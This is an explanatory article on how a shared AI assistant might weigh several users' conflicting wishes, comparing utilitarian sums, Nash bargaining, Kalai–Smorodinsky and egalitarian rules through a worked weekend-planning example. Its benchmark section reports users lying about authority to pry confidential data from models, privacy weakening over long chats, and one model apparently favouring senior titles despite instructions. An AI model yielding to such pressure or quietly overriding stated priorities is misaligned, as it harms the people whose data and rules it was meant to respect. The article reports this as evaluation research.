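# Bargaining and egalitarian objectives for an AI assistant shared by several people

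## Why is adding up everyone's utility not the only choice for a shared assistant?

A shared AI assistant acts for several people at once, such as the members of a household or a team at work. Many of its decisions affect all of them, like what the household eats for dinner or when the team meets. When people want different things, no decision suits everyone fully, so the assistant's designer has to decide what it should aim for. The usual answer is to put a number on how good each outcome is for each person, add up the numbers and pick the outcome with the highest total. Economists have worked out several other answers since 1950, and AI researchers have started to train systems on them.

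The problem used to be mostly hypothetical. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asked how a domestic robot should compromise when the couple who bought it give it conflicting commands. Companies now offer assistants of roughly this kind. Shane (2026), in *The new CC, an AI agent built for families*, announced that Google Labs was expanding its agent CC to groups, beginning with families and households. CC has its own Google account, and up to six people can share information with it. According to Oberoi (2026), in *This Google AI experiment wants to become your family’s unpaid intern*, it keeps a family calendar, writes a shared daily brief and can draw up weekly meal plans. In September 2026 it was still an early experiment, open only to users in the United States.

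Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a single copy of Claude that takes on tasks from anyone in a channel of the workplace chat program Slack. The announcement covers permissions, spending limits and activity logs, but it contains no rule for two colleagues who want opposite things. OpenAI announced a pilot of group chats in *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025). According to *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, it stopped people from starting new groups on 9 July 2026, though it still wants ChatGPT to become more collaborative.

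### Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana and Ben share an assistant that plans their weekends together, and it has three plans to choose from. Plan A is Ana's favourite and does nothing for Ben, plan B is the reverse, and plan C is a compromise. The table shows each plan's *utility* for each person, which is a number for how good the outcome is by that person's own preferences. The last two rows are averages per weekend.

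| Plan | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| A and B on alternate weekends | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| A and C on alternate weekends | 8 | 1.5 | 9.5 |

An assistant that maximises the *utilitarian sum*, the total of everyone's utility, chooses plan A every weekend because it has the highest total, so Ben never gets anything. Switching to the compromise would lower the total, because Ana would lose 4 and Ben would gain only 3.

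The standard way to get these numbers is to look at a person's choices between gambles, a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a rigorous basis in the 1940s. If Ben is indifferent between plan C for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of plan B, his best, and a 25% chance of plan A, his worst, then C lies three quarters of the way from his worst plan to his best, which is 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. Ana's 6 out of 10 for C likewise means that she is indifferent between C and a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B.

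A person's choices between gambles fix only the relative spacing of that person's utility numbers. They do not determine where zero lies or how large a unit is, so Ana's and Ben's choices can't show that Ana's best weekend is worth 10 and Ben's only 4. That requires an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgement that one person's utility level or gain is larger than another's. The utilitarian sum depends on such judgements. If each of Ben's units counted double, plan C would have the highest total, with 12 against 10 for plan A.

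### Mixing plans

The assistant's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions or responses, can pick among plans at random or alternate between them. If the assistant plans A on half the weekends and C on the other half, Ana averages 8 and Ben 1.5, halfway between the two plans. Other proportions give the other points on the line between (10, 0) and (6, 3), and mixtures of all three plans fill in the triangle with corners A, B and C. This triangle is the *feasible set*, the set of all combinations of expected utilities that some policy of the assistant can produce. Critch and Russell (2017) prove more generally, in *Servant of Many Masters*, that when an assistant can mix policies, the feasible set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents.

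Random choice and alternation give the same averages, but people may experience them very differently. In Critch and Russell's model, the assistant picks a policy at random once, at the start, and keeps to it. A single coin toss between A and B would give Ana and Ben expected utilities of 5 and 2, but after the toss one of them would get nothing from then on. If the assistant alternates, both actually receive those averages, as long as a weekend's value does not depend on earlier weekends.

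Some points in the triangle are worse for both people than another available point. Plan C, at (6, 3), is better for both than taking turns with each other's favourite, at (5, 2), even though taking turns may look like the obvious fair arrangement. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* when no feasible alternative makes one person better off without making another worse off. Here, the Pareto-optimal outcomes lie on the two edges of the triangle from A to C and from C to B. Few people would object to an assistant that stays on those edges. The dispute is about which point on them it should choose, because every move along an edge helps one person and hurts the other.

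The standard case for maximising a weighted sum of utilities is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. In Critch and Russell's version, if people share the same beliefs about what each policy will lead to, a Pareto-optimal policy is one that maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities, but the theorem does not determine the weights.

In the example, the assistant's plan depends on the weights. With equal weights, it plans A. It plans C if a unit of Ben's utility counts for between 4/3 and 6 units of Ana's, and B if it counts for more than 6. At exactly 4/3, plans A and C and all their mixtures tie. A weighted sum can therefore select any corner of the triangle, but it can never single out a mixture, such as A and C on alternate weekends. A designer who thinks a particular mixture is right needs an objective other than a weighted sum, or a separate rule for breaking ties.

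Adding up utilities with fixed weights can also fail when people disagree about facts. Critch and Russell imagine a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. A policy of giving the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green has an expected value of 27 for each of them by their own estimates, compared with 20 from sharing. A robot that looks at the cake first and then maximises a sum with fixed weights cannot follow this policy. In effect, the weights have to shift towards whoever predicted the colour better. Ana and Ben do not have this problem because they agree about what each weekend would be like.

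### Rewards and learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a common way to train a system to pursue an objective over time. At each step the system is in some *state*, which for the weekend planner might include the weather forecast and what Ana and Ben did last time. It takes an *action*, here a plan, and receives a *reward*, a number that rates the result. The *return* is the total reward over the run, often with later rewards counting for less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

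With two people there are two rewards each weekend and two returns at the end, but an ordinary learning algorithm needs a single number. The sum is appealing partly because it works with such an algorithm unchanged. Adding Ana's and Ben's rewards each weekend and totalling them over a year gives the same result as totalling each person's rewards first and then adding the totals. This isn't true of a product. If the assistant plans A one weekend and B the next, Ana ends with 10 and Ben with 4, so the product of their totals is 40, but the product of their rewards on each weekend is zero.

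In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) formulated the general problem of a robot that assists several people, each with a private reward function that the robot has to infer from their actions. They named two possible objectives, maximizing the sum of everyone's rewards and maximizing the lowest individual reward, and then used the sum.

For an assistant built on a language model, there is often no ready-made reward. Developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) instead. People look at two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the developers fit a *reward model* to these choices: a learned function that predicts how much a person or group likes a response. The fit usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which the chance that someone prefers response 1 to response 2 depends on the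 difference between their scores r₁ and r₂:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an option's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Developers choose the reward model that makes people's recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change any prediction. This is one reason people's choices between options are a poor guide to how well off one person is compared with another.

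In the last step the developers train the assistant to score well on the reward model while staying close to the *reference policy*, the model as it was before preference training. If π is the new policy and π₀ the reference policy, the training objective is

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two policies' response probabilities differ, and β sets how much that difference costs. The penalty is there because reward models make mistakes. A policy that moves far from the responses people compared may find ones that score highly and that nobody would want.

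### How current models handle several users

This procedure doesn't keep Ana's comparisons separate from Ben's. If both go into one pool, the reward model learns what an average user prefers. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the whole training process assumes a single user. Standard chat data has one slot for "the user", so requests from several people reach the model as one block of text with names attached. Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations then teaches the model one best response, and RLHF usually gives that response one score.

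To test how well such models handle several people, Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, Muses-Bench, and ran 26 models on it. In one scenario, users give conflicting instructions. For example, a chief executive might order a halt to the development of a new model, while an engineer asks to continue it and to post updates on a personal blog. The model has to choose which requests to follow, with higher authority overriding lower, and then carry them out. The better models choose well, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro scoring 97.3 out of 100. They have more trouble carrying out the requests when instructions conflict. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% when users' instructions were consistent to 86.8% when they clashed, and that of Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%.

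It is less clear that the number of users explains this drop. When Yang and colleagues showed four models only the request of a top-ranking person from each conflict, Qwen3-30B improved by 11 points, GPT-4o mini improved by about 6, GPT-5.2 barely changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 7 points worse.

In the access-control scenario, the model guards confidential material such as a salary database, which a human resources director may see and an engineer may not. Some users lie about their authority or put pressure on the model. The models trade off protecting privacy against serving the people who have a right to the information. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for serving authorized users, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 for privacy and 84.1 for serving authorized users. Some models also protected privacy less well as conversations grew longer. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy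 score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth.

Scheduling a meeting was the hardest task. Participants have different free times and may not mention all of them at once, so the model has to ask, keep track of the answers and find a slot that works. The most successful model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, succeeded in 80.1% of cases. Yang and colleagues then reran the task on four older models with the same calendars and constraints, but with one organiser speaking for everybody. Success rose by 15 to 32 points. For example, GPT-5.2 went from 63.0% to 94.4% when the participants' availability was known from the start. This comparison shows more reliably than the raw scores that dealing with several people is difficult in itself, because the raw scores depend heavily on which language model plays the participants. Using a weaker one lowered success by 3 to 28 points.

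All of these tests, however, specify in advance how much each person's wishes count. The first scenario ranks people by authority, the second lists who is authorised, and the third gives everyone equal weight once the required participants can attend. Yang and colleagues write that they test "compliance with explicit multi-principal policies, not general preference aggregation". A model with a perfect score could still be unable to work out which weekend to plan for Ana and Ben. A benchmark on group travel planning addresses this kind of question more directly.

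Models may also give some people more weight than others without being told to. In one variant of the instruction test, Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles and stated in the prompt that titles did not matter. Three of the four models they tried followed the stated order as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, which suggests that it relied partly on seniority. If a designer gives no rule at all, tendencies like this could determine whose preferences the assistant favors.

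Three families of rules are alternatives to adding up utilities. Bargaining solutions start from the *disagreement point*, the utilities people get if they reach no agreement. The best known, the *Nash bargaining solution*, maximises the product of people's gains over that point. *Nash social welfare* is also a product, or a geometric mean, but of utilities measured from a fixed zero. *Maxmin* rules, also called egalitarian or Rawlsian, make the lowest utility in the group as high as possible.

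## What does the Nash bargaining solution choose, and why?

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what each of two people should expect to gain when they can cooperate in several ways but prefer different ones. His examples included trade between two countries and wage talks between an employer and a union. He assumed that both people are highly rational, bargain equally well and know each other's preferences.

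Nash's solution depends only on the feasible set and the disagreement point, d. The feasible set must be convex, which it is whenever the two people can agree to let chance decide between outcomes.

Suppose that the assistant plans nothing if Ana and Ben can't agree, and that an unplanned weekend is worth 0 to each of them, so the disagreement point is d = (0, 0). Other disagreement points would give other results. Adding this option turns the triangle of feasible outcomes into a four-sided shape with corners (0, 0), A, C and B. The Pareto-optimal outcomes are still those on the edges from A to C and from C to B.

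### The product of gains

The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome with the largest value of

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

among those that leave neither person worse off than at d. With d = (0, 0), this is just Ana's utility times Ben's.

On the edge from A to C, Ben gains three quarters of a unit for each unit that Ana gives up. If Ana gets a, Ben gets 0.75(10 − a), and the product is 0.75a(10 − a). This peaks at a = 5, but the edge stops at a = 6, so the product rises all the way from A to C. On the edge from C to B, Ben gets 4 − a/6. The product a(4 − a/6) peaks at a = 12, which is beyond this edge, so it falls all the way from C to B as a drops from 6 to 0. The maximum is therefore plan C every weekend, with a product of 6 × 3 = 18. Alternating between A and C gives 8 × 1.5 = 12, and between A and B gives 5 × 2 = 10.

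The product responds to percentage changes in utility. Moving from C to the alternation of A and C raises Ana's utility by a third, from 6 to 8, but halves Ben's, from 3 to 1.5, so the product falls. The utilitarian sum rises because Ana gains 2 units and Ben loses only 1.5.

Nash's own example is a barter between Bill, who owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack, who owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash made up a value for each object to each person. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives Jack everything except the box and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a total of 17. Other trades reach a total of 18, including one in which Bill gives up only the book and Jack gains nothing.

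It is often easier to work with logarithms. The outcome that maximises a product also maximises the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so for any number of people the rule becomes

maximise Σ log(uᵢ − dᵢ)

The rule requires at least one feasible outcome in which everybody gains. The logarithm of a person's gain falls without limit as the gain approaches zero, so the rule never chooses an outcome that leaves anyone at the disagreement point.

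A weighted version multiplies each logarithm by a positive weight pᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (Shamsian, Navon and colleagues, 2023) uses it to train a neural network on several tasks at once. It treats each task as a bargainer and gives the tasks different weights, because the main task matters more than the ones that support it.

If Ana's weight is p and Ben's is 1 − p, the assistant chooses plan C for any p between 0.25 and 0.6. Above 0.6, it mixes in plan A so that Ana averages 10p. At p = 0.8, the assistant alternates between A and C, so Ana averages 8 and Ben 1.5. No weighted sum could single out this alternation.

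Such weights can also arise from the number of people on each side. Kalai (1977), in *Non-Symmetric Nash Solutions for Replications of 2-Person Bargaining*, derived weighted solutions from problems that contain several copies of the same bargainer. If a household consisted of four people with Ana's utilities and Ben, the ordinary product would be a⁴ × b. Maximising it gives the same result as a weight of 0.8 for Ana in the two-person problem. Under the unweighted rule, a minority still gets something, but its share shrinks as the majority grows.

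### The four axioms and the proof

Nash began with conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proved that only maximizing the product meets them all. Ozdaglar (2005) states them as four axioms in *Game Theory*.

The first is Pareto-optimality. The second is symmetry, which requires that the two people get equal utilities if the problem looks the same after they swap places. Nash took this to express their equal skill at bargaining.

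The third axiom is invariance to each person's scale and zero. Suppose Ben rates his weekends from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 4, so that plan B is worth 100 and plan C 75. His choices between gambles are the same as before, so the assistant should plan the same weekends. The Nash solution is still C, because every product is 25 times as large. But maximizing the utilitarian sum would now select Ben's favourite plan, B, instead of Ana's, A, because the totals are 100 for B, 81 for C and 10 for A. Adding a constant to all of Ben's numbers doesn't change the Nash solution either, since his utility at the disagreement point rises by the same amount.

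The fourth axiom is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. If some options disappear but the chosen outcome and the disagreement point remain, the choice should stay the same.

It is easy to check that the product satisfies all four. The harder part is to show that nothing else does, and Nash's proof takes five steps:

1. Rescale the utilities so that the outcome with the largest product becomes (1, 1). Here this means dividing Ana's numbers by 6 and Ben's by 3. Plan C becomes (1, 1), A becomes (1.67, 0) and B becomes (0, 1.33). The invariance axiom allows this.
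2. Show that no feasible outcome now has a total above 2. Suppose there were one, such as (2, 0.3). Choosing it 10% of the time and (1, 1) the rest of the time would give (1.1, 0.93), whose product is 1.023. But (1, 1) was supposed to have the largest product, so no such outcome can exist. The same argument works for any total above 2, if the share of the new outcome is small enough.
3. Draw a large square around the feasible set, with one side along the line where the two utilities add up to 2. Place it so that it is symmetrical between the two people.
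4. Imagine that every point in the square were feasible. By symmetry the two people would get equal utilities, and by Pareto-optimality the outcome would lie on the side where the total is 2. Only (1, 1) fits both conditions.
5. Remove the imaginary points. The outcome (1, 1) is still available, so by independence it is still the solution. Undoing the rescaling gives (6, 3), which is plan C.

The second step also shows how the product relates to weighted sums. Dividing Ana's utility by 6 and Ben's by 3 has the same effect as counting each of Ben's units double, and C has the highest total with that weighting. These weights follow from the Nash solution, so the designer doesn't have to choose them beforehand, as a weighted sum would require.

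### The dispute over irrelevant alternatives

The last step of the proof discards a lot of information. After rescaling, Ana's best possible weekend is worth 1.67 and Ben's 1.33, but the solution would be the same if those numbers were different, as long as no outcome had a total above 2. Critics have objected to the independence axiom for this reason since at least the 1950s.

Nash defended this axiom by arguing that if two people would agree on a fair bargain from a long list of options, they should also be willing to promise not to pursue certain others, since they wouldn't choose those anyway. A lecture handout from HSE (2012), a university in Moscow, compares the axiom to consistency in one person's choices. Someone who picks fish from a full menu shouldn't switch to pasta because the soup has run out. The handout adds that the axiom suits an arbitrator's proposal particularly well.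 *Fair Bargains* likewise describes a reading of bargaining axioms as properties of a fair arbitrator's choices, and the designer of a shared assistant is in a position close to that arbitrator's.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) objected to Nash's rule with two examples in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*. In the first, the feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1), and Nash's rule gives both people 0.75. In the second, the corner at (0.75, 0.75) moves to (1, 0.7). Whatever the first person gets, the second can now get at least as much as before, and usually more. But Nash's rule picks (1, 0.7), so the second person's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

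This can happen to Ben too. Suppose the assistant finds a new plan D, worth 10 to Ana and 2.8 to Ben. The product for D is 28, so Nash's rule switches from C to D, and Ben gets 2.8 instead of 3. Planning D on 70% of weekends and B on the rest would have avoided this loss, giving Ana 7 and Ben 3.16, both more than under C. The usual defence of Nash's choice is that Ana's gain of two thirds far outweighs Ben's loss of 7%, but Ben could fairly ask why he should lose anything.

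Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with a *monotonicity* axiom. Suppose the feasible set changes so that Ana's maximum utility stays the same and, for every utility she might get, the most Ben can get is at least as high as before. Then Ben should not end up with less. Together with the other three axioms, this leads to a different rule for two people. The *ideal point* combines the most each person could get if the other got no less than at the disagreement point. The rule chooses the best feasible outcome that gives both people the same fraction of their largest possible gain.

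Ana's largest possible gain is 10 and Ben's is 4, so Ben must get 0.4 units for each unit of Ana's. On the edge from A to C he gets 0.75(10 − a), so

0.75(10 − a) = 0.4a

and a = 7.5 / 1.15 = 6.52. Ben gets 0.4 × 6.52 = 2.61, and both have 65% of their ideal. The assistant achieves this by planning A on about 13% of weekends and C on the others. If plan D became available, the solution would move to (7.69, 3.08), and both would gain.

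The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies the invariance axiom, because rating Ben's weekends out of 100 changes his ideal in the same proportion as everything else. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) mistakenly lists it as not scale-invariant. It does violate the independence axiom. Suppose plan A is a trip that Ana and Ben can book on at most one weekend in four. That lowers Ana's best possible average from 10 to 7. The 13% mixture is still available, but the solution moves to (5.42, 3.10), with plan B on about 10% of weekends and no trips. Ana loses more than a unit because of a limit on trips that she wasn't going to reach. Nash's rule selects plan C with or without the limit.

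No rule can avoid both kinds of complaint while keeping the other three axioms. Rachmilevitch explains in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* that Nash's is the only such rule that satisfies independence, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's is the only one that satisfies monotonicity. Other rules lie between these two. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) relaxes Nash's independence axiom and arrives at weighted products whose weights depend on the problem.

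People with a stake in the result may favour the axioms that help them, as Nalebuff (2019) points out about real negotiations. Here Ana would argue for monotonicity, which gives her 6.52 instead of 6, and Ben for independence, which gives him 3 instead of 2.61. Nalebuff also cites a 1986 result by Van Damme, in which a procedure for settling disputes between rival solutions leads to Nash's.

*A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) measures how far apart solutions can be when each person's utility runs from 0 at disagreement to 1 at the ideal. For Ana and Ben, the distance between Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's is about 0.11. The largest possible distance between the two is about 0.37, in a problem where Nash's rule gives (½, 1) and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives (⅔, ⅔). Maximising the sum of the rescaled utilities can lead to an outcome about 0.71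 away from either, so in the worst case the choice between a bargaining rule and a sum matters more than the choice between these two bargaining rules.

Monotonicity is attractive for a shared assistant because users will resent an upgrade that makes them worse off. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires the designer to know the best outcome each person could get. When an assistant can do many things, that outcome isn't obvious, and a user could win a larger share by suggesting plans that nobody else would accept. Nash's rule is therefore safer when the list of options is open-ended.

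The economist Peitler objects that both rules sometimes require an arbitrator to strictly prefer a coin toss to each of the outcomes it decides between. For example, plans A and B each have a Nash product of zero, while an even mixture of the two has a product of 10. Peitler considers this preference irrational because he thinks a mixture should be no better than the best outcome in it. He argues instead for rescaling each person's utilities to the same range and adding them up, which also selects plan C here. But a parent with one concert ticket and two children may reasonably prefer tossing a coin to giving the ticket to either child, so a fair rule can reasonably rank a mixture above the outcomes in it.

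### More than two people, and equal gains

With three people, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can require wasting utility. Suppose they have two plans, worth (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and get nothing if they disagree. Each could gain at most 1. Alternating between the plans gives (½, ½, 1), so the third person gets their maximum while the other two get half of theirs. The only way to equalise these fractions is to waste half of the third person's utility, which helps nobody. *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games* proves that no Pareto-optimal rule can satisfy all the other axioms for more than two people.

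Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, therefore changed the axioms. Imai's rule raises the smallest fraction as far as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. In the example, it chooses (½, ½, 1), as does Nash's rule, whose axioms work for larger groups without changes.

A third solution, the *egalitarian solution*, gives everyone the same gain in utility units instead of the same fraction of an ideal. It comes from *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977), which studies rules that keep people's gains in a fixed ratio. The egalitarian solution is the case where that ratio is one to one, and it makes the smallest gain over the disagreement point as large as possible.

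Ana and Ben have equal utilities at a point on the edge from C to B, where 4 − a/6 = a. This gives a = 24/7, or 3.43 for each of them. The assistant plans C on 57% of weekends and B on 43%.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Weekend plans | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 10 | 0 | A always | 0 |
| Nash | 6 | 3 | C always | 18 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.52 | 2.61 | A 13%, C 87% | 17.0 |
| Egalitarian | 3.43 | 3.43 | C 57%, B 43% | 11.8 |

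Because everyone gains equally, the rule is monotonic in a stronger sense, meaning that adding options without removing any never leaves anyone with less. The rule also gives the same result whether people bargain in stages or over everything at once. For example, Ana and Ben could first settle a smaller problem, then treat that settlement as the new disagreement point and bargain over what remains.

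The egalitarian solution violates the invariance axiom. If Ben's weekends are rated out of 100, plan C is worth 75 to him, and the point of equal utility moves to the edge from A to C. Both then get 9.49, which the assistant achieves by planning A, Ana's favourite, on 87% of weekends. Before the rescaling it never planned A, although Ben's tastes are the same. The egalitarian solution therefore makes sense only with an interpersonal comparison that establishes how much a unit of Ben's utility is worth relative to a unit of Ana's. Maxmin also needs an interpersonal comparison when it is used as a general welfare rule.

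### Why cautious people get less

An assistant's users might not expect that, when people divide something between them, Nash's rule tends to give less to a person who is more *risk-averse* (less willing to gamble).

In Garrido-Merchán's example, two people divide a pie, and both get nothing if they disagree. The first is risk-neutral and values a share x at x. The second is cautious and values a share y at √y, so a quarter of the pie for certain is worth as much to them as an even chance of the whole pie or nothing. Nash's rule maximises x√(1 − x), which gives the first person x = ⅔ and the cautious person only a third.

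The reason is again that the rule compares percentage gains. Starting from equal halves, an extra 1% of the pie raises the first person's utility by about 2% but the second person's by only about 1%, because half the pie is already worth 0.71 to someone who values the whole at 1. The rule keeps moving pie to the first person until a little more would raise either person's utility by the same percentage. Ozdaglar proves more generally that when people divide a good and one person's utility function becomes more sharply curved in this way, the other person's share does not fall and usually grows.

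The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule reduces the effect but still gives the cautious person less than half of the pie, at 38%. The effect can also appear in the weekend example. Suppose Ben were more cautious and would accept plan C in place of a gamble with a 90% chance of plan B and a 10% chance of plan A, so that plan C was worth 3.6 to him instead of 3. Nash's rule would still choose plan C every weekend, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would choose plan A on 23% of weekends instead of 13%. Ben would get more of the weekends he likes least because he is more willing to compromise.

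However, Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, show that caution can help a bargainer when the possible agreements are gambles that might leave someone worse off than no agreement. A cautious person then needs better terms to make the risk worthwhile. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, argue that the usual result, that caution hurts a bargainer, can fail if one person is more cautious than the other over almost all outcomes but not quite all.

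In a real negotiation, we would expect a cautious person to get less, because fear that the talks will collapse makes people settle. Ana and Ben face no such danger if the assistant decides for them. It can offer guaranteed outcomes, so Ben's dislike of gambling seems irrelevant to what he deserves. The Nash solution would also give people a reason to pretend to be less cautious than they are when the assistant asks about their preferences.

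However, the curve in a person's utility may reflect more than a dislike of risk. Half the pie may really give the second person 71% of the benefit of the whole, because that person is soon full. Giving the first person more than half then looks reasonable, and a rule that equalised their benefits would do so too. Choices between gambles can't separate the two explanations. A designer who uses such choices to measure utility should therefore be wary of Nash's rule when people differ mainly in their willingness to take risks, because the rule would penalise caution with a smaller share, which an assistant has no need to do.

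### Bargaining by alternating offers

A second argument for Nash's solution starts from how people negotiate. In a 1982 model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two people take turns proposing how to divide a pie. Each refusal causes a delay, which reduces the value of any share to a fraction δ of what it was before.

Suppose the person making an offer can keep a share s. The other person could refuse and keep s by making the next offer, but because that comes a round later, it is worth only δs now. The first person therefore has to offer δs and keeps s = 1 − δs, so s = 1/(1 + δ). By Garrido-Merchán's figures, the person who goes first gets two thirds of the pie if δ is 0.5, 52.6% if it is 0.9 and 50.25% if it is 0.99. As the two become more patient, the advantage of going first disappears and the split approaches Nash's solution.

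*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares a model in which people settle because they are impatient with one in which they settle because the talks might break down. It shows that the outcome in both models approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small. The utilities and the disagreement point have to match the source of that pressure. For example, if the source is the risk of breakdown, the utilities have to reflect people's attitudes to risk.

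Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson (1992), in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, restated the solution in terms of threats, which shows why negotiation leads to the outcome with the largest product. Suppose plan C has been proposed and Ana holds out for alternating between A and C. She would get 8 instead of 6, so the demand is worth making only if the chance of breakdown is below 25%. Ben would get 1.5 instead of 3 if he gave in, so he does better to insist on C as long as the chance of breakdown is below 50%. Whenever Ana is willing to take the risk, so is Ben, and her demand fails. Only the outcome with the largest product survives every such demand from either side. A more cautious person tolerates less risk of breakdown, so caution puts people at a disadvantage under this rule.

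These results only partly apply to a designer's choice. They predict what Ana and Ben would get if they negotiated for themselves, which has some practical value because Ben would have a reason to stop using the assistant if it gave him much less than he could get by haggling with Ana. But the prediction also includes advantages that few people would call fair. In Ozdaglar's version of the alternating-offers model, if Ben discounts the future at twice Ana's rate, Ana's share approaches two thirds of the pie as the time between offers shrinks towards zero. A designer can use the negotiated result as a guide to what users will accept, but needs the axioms or some other moral argument to call it fair.

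Even predicting the outcome is harder for a larger household. The axioms extend to any number of people, but when three or more take turns making offers, many different divisions can be stable, so the model no longer predicts a single one.

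## What should count as disagreement when people share an assistant?

In wage talks, the disagreement point is obvious. If the union and the employer can't agree, there may be a strike, and each side has some idea of what it would cost. People who share an assistant rarely face such a breakdown. If Ana and Ben want different weekends, the assistant will still do something, and its designer decides what. So far their disagreement point, d, has been an unplanned weekend worth nothing to either of them. Other choices of d lead to different weekends, even if the plans and everyone's tastes stay the same.

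Suppose Ana gets d₁ and Ben gets d₂ if they disagree. On the edge from A to C, the product of gains is (a − d₁) × (0.75(10 − a) − d₂), where a is Ana's utility, and it peaks at

a = 5 + d₁/2 − 2d₂/3

On this edge, an extra unit in Ana's fallback raises what she gets in the agreement by half a unit, and an extra unit in Ben's lowers it by two thirds of a unit. If the formula gives less than 6, Nash's rule selects plan C, or a mix of C and B if Ben's fallback is above 2 + d₁/6.

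### Baselines that a designer can set

The simplest baseline is what each person would get without the assistant's help. With d = (0, 0), Nash's rule gives (6, 3). But this baseline favours whoever needs the assistant least. If Ben liked staying at home and valued an unplanned weekend at 2.5, d would be (0, 2.5) and the result would be (4.5, 3.25), with Ben getting his favourite plan on a quarter of weekends. Someone who can't easily organise a weekend without the assistant, perhaps because of a disability, would have a weaker claim than someone who uses it for convenience.

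Engineers who use bargaining rules to balance several design goals have other ways to choose d. Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021), in *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*, describe a standard choice called the nadir point, which combines the worst results each party gets at any Pareto-optimal outcome. For Ana and Ben this is (0, 0) again, because plan A gives Ben nothing and plan B gives Ana nothing. Another option is for each party to state the least it would accept, but this gives people a reason to exaggerate. Ben could get 3.25 just by claiming he wouldn't accept less than 2.5.

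A designer can also use the status quo as the disagreement point. Suppose that before they had the assistant, Ana chose the plan on three weekends out of four and Ben chose it on the fourth. Then d is (7.5, 1) and Nash's rule gives (8.08, 1.44). If Ben had chosen on three weekends out of four instead, d would be (2.5, 3) and the result would be (4.25, 3.29). Ana's average would be about half what it was in the first case, only because she used to get her way less often. If one person already gets their favourite plan every weekend, no change can help both, so the rule keeps that arrangement.

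But starting from the present does protect people from losing out when the assistant improves. With d = (0, 0), adding plan D lowered Ben's utility from 3 to 2.8. If the existing agreement of (6, 3) becomes the disagreement point, the rule gives (7.17, 3.14) and both gain.

Some methods for training neural networks use the network's current state as the disagreement point at each step. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes one by Navon and colleagues, which treats the tasks a network is learning as parties bargaining over the next small change to it, with no change if they disagree.

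With RLHF, the reference policy is another possible baseline. Learned rewards have no natural zero, but measuring gains from the reference policy avoids this problem because a gain is a difference between two rewards. If the reference policy picked each of the three plans a third of the time, d would be (5.33, 2.33) and Nash's rule would give (6.11, 2.92), which is close to plan C. But how often a language model picks each plan depends on its training text. If most weekends in that text resembled Ana's favourite, the model might pick A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. Then d would be (8.6, 0.7) and the result (8.83, 0.88). People whose tastes are common in the training text would start with an advantage that nobody had decided to give them.

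If disagreement means a coin toss over who decides, it no longer depends on history and training data. Ana would choose A and Ben would choose B, so d = (5, 2). Nobody has to toss the coin, because only the averages matter. Nash's rule selects plan A on one weekend in 24 and plan C on the others, which gives (6.17, 2.875). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is (6.4, 2.7). The egalitarian solution is (6, 3), which gives each of them one unit more than the toss.

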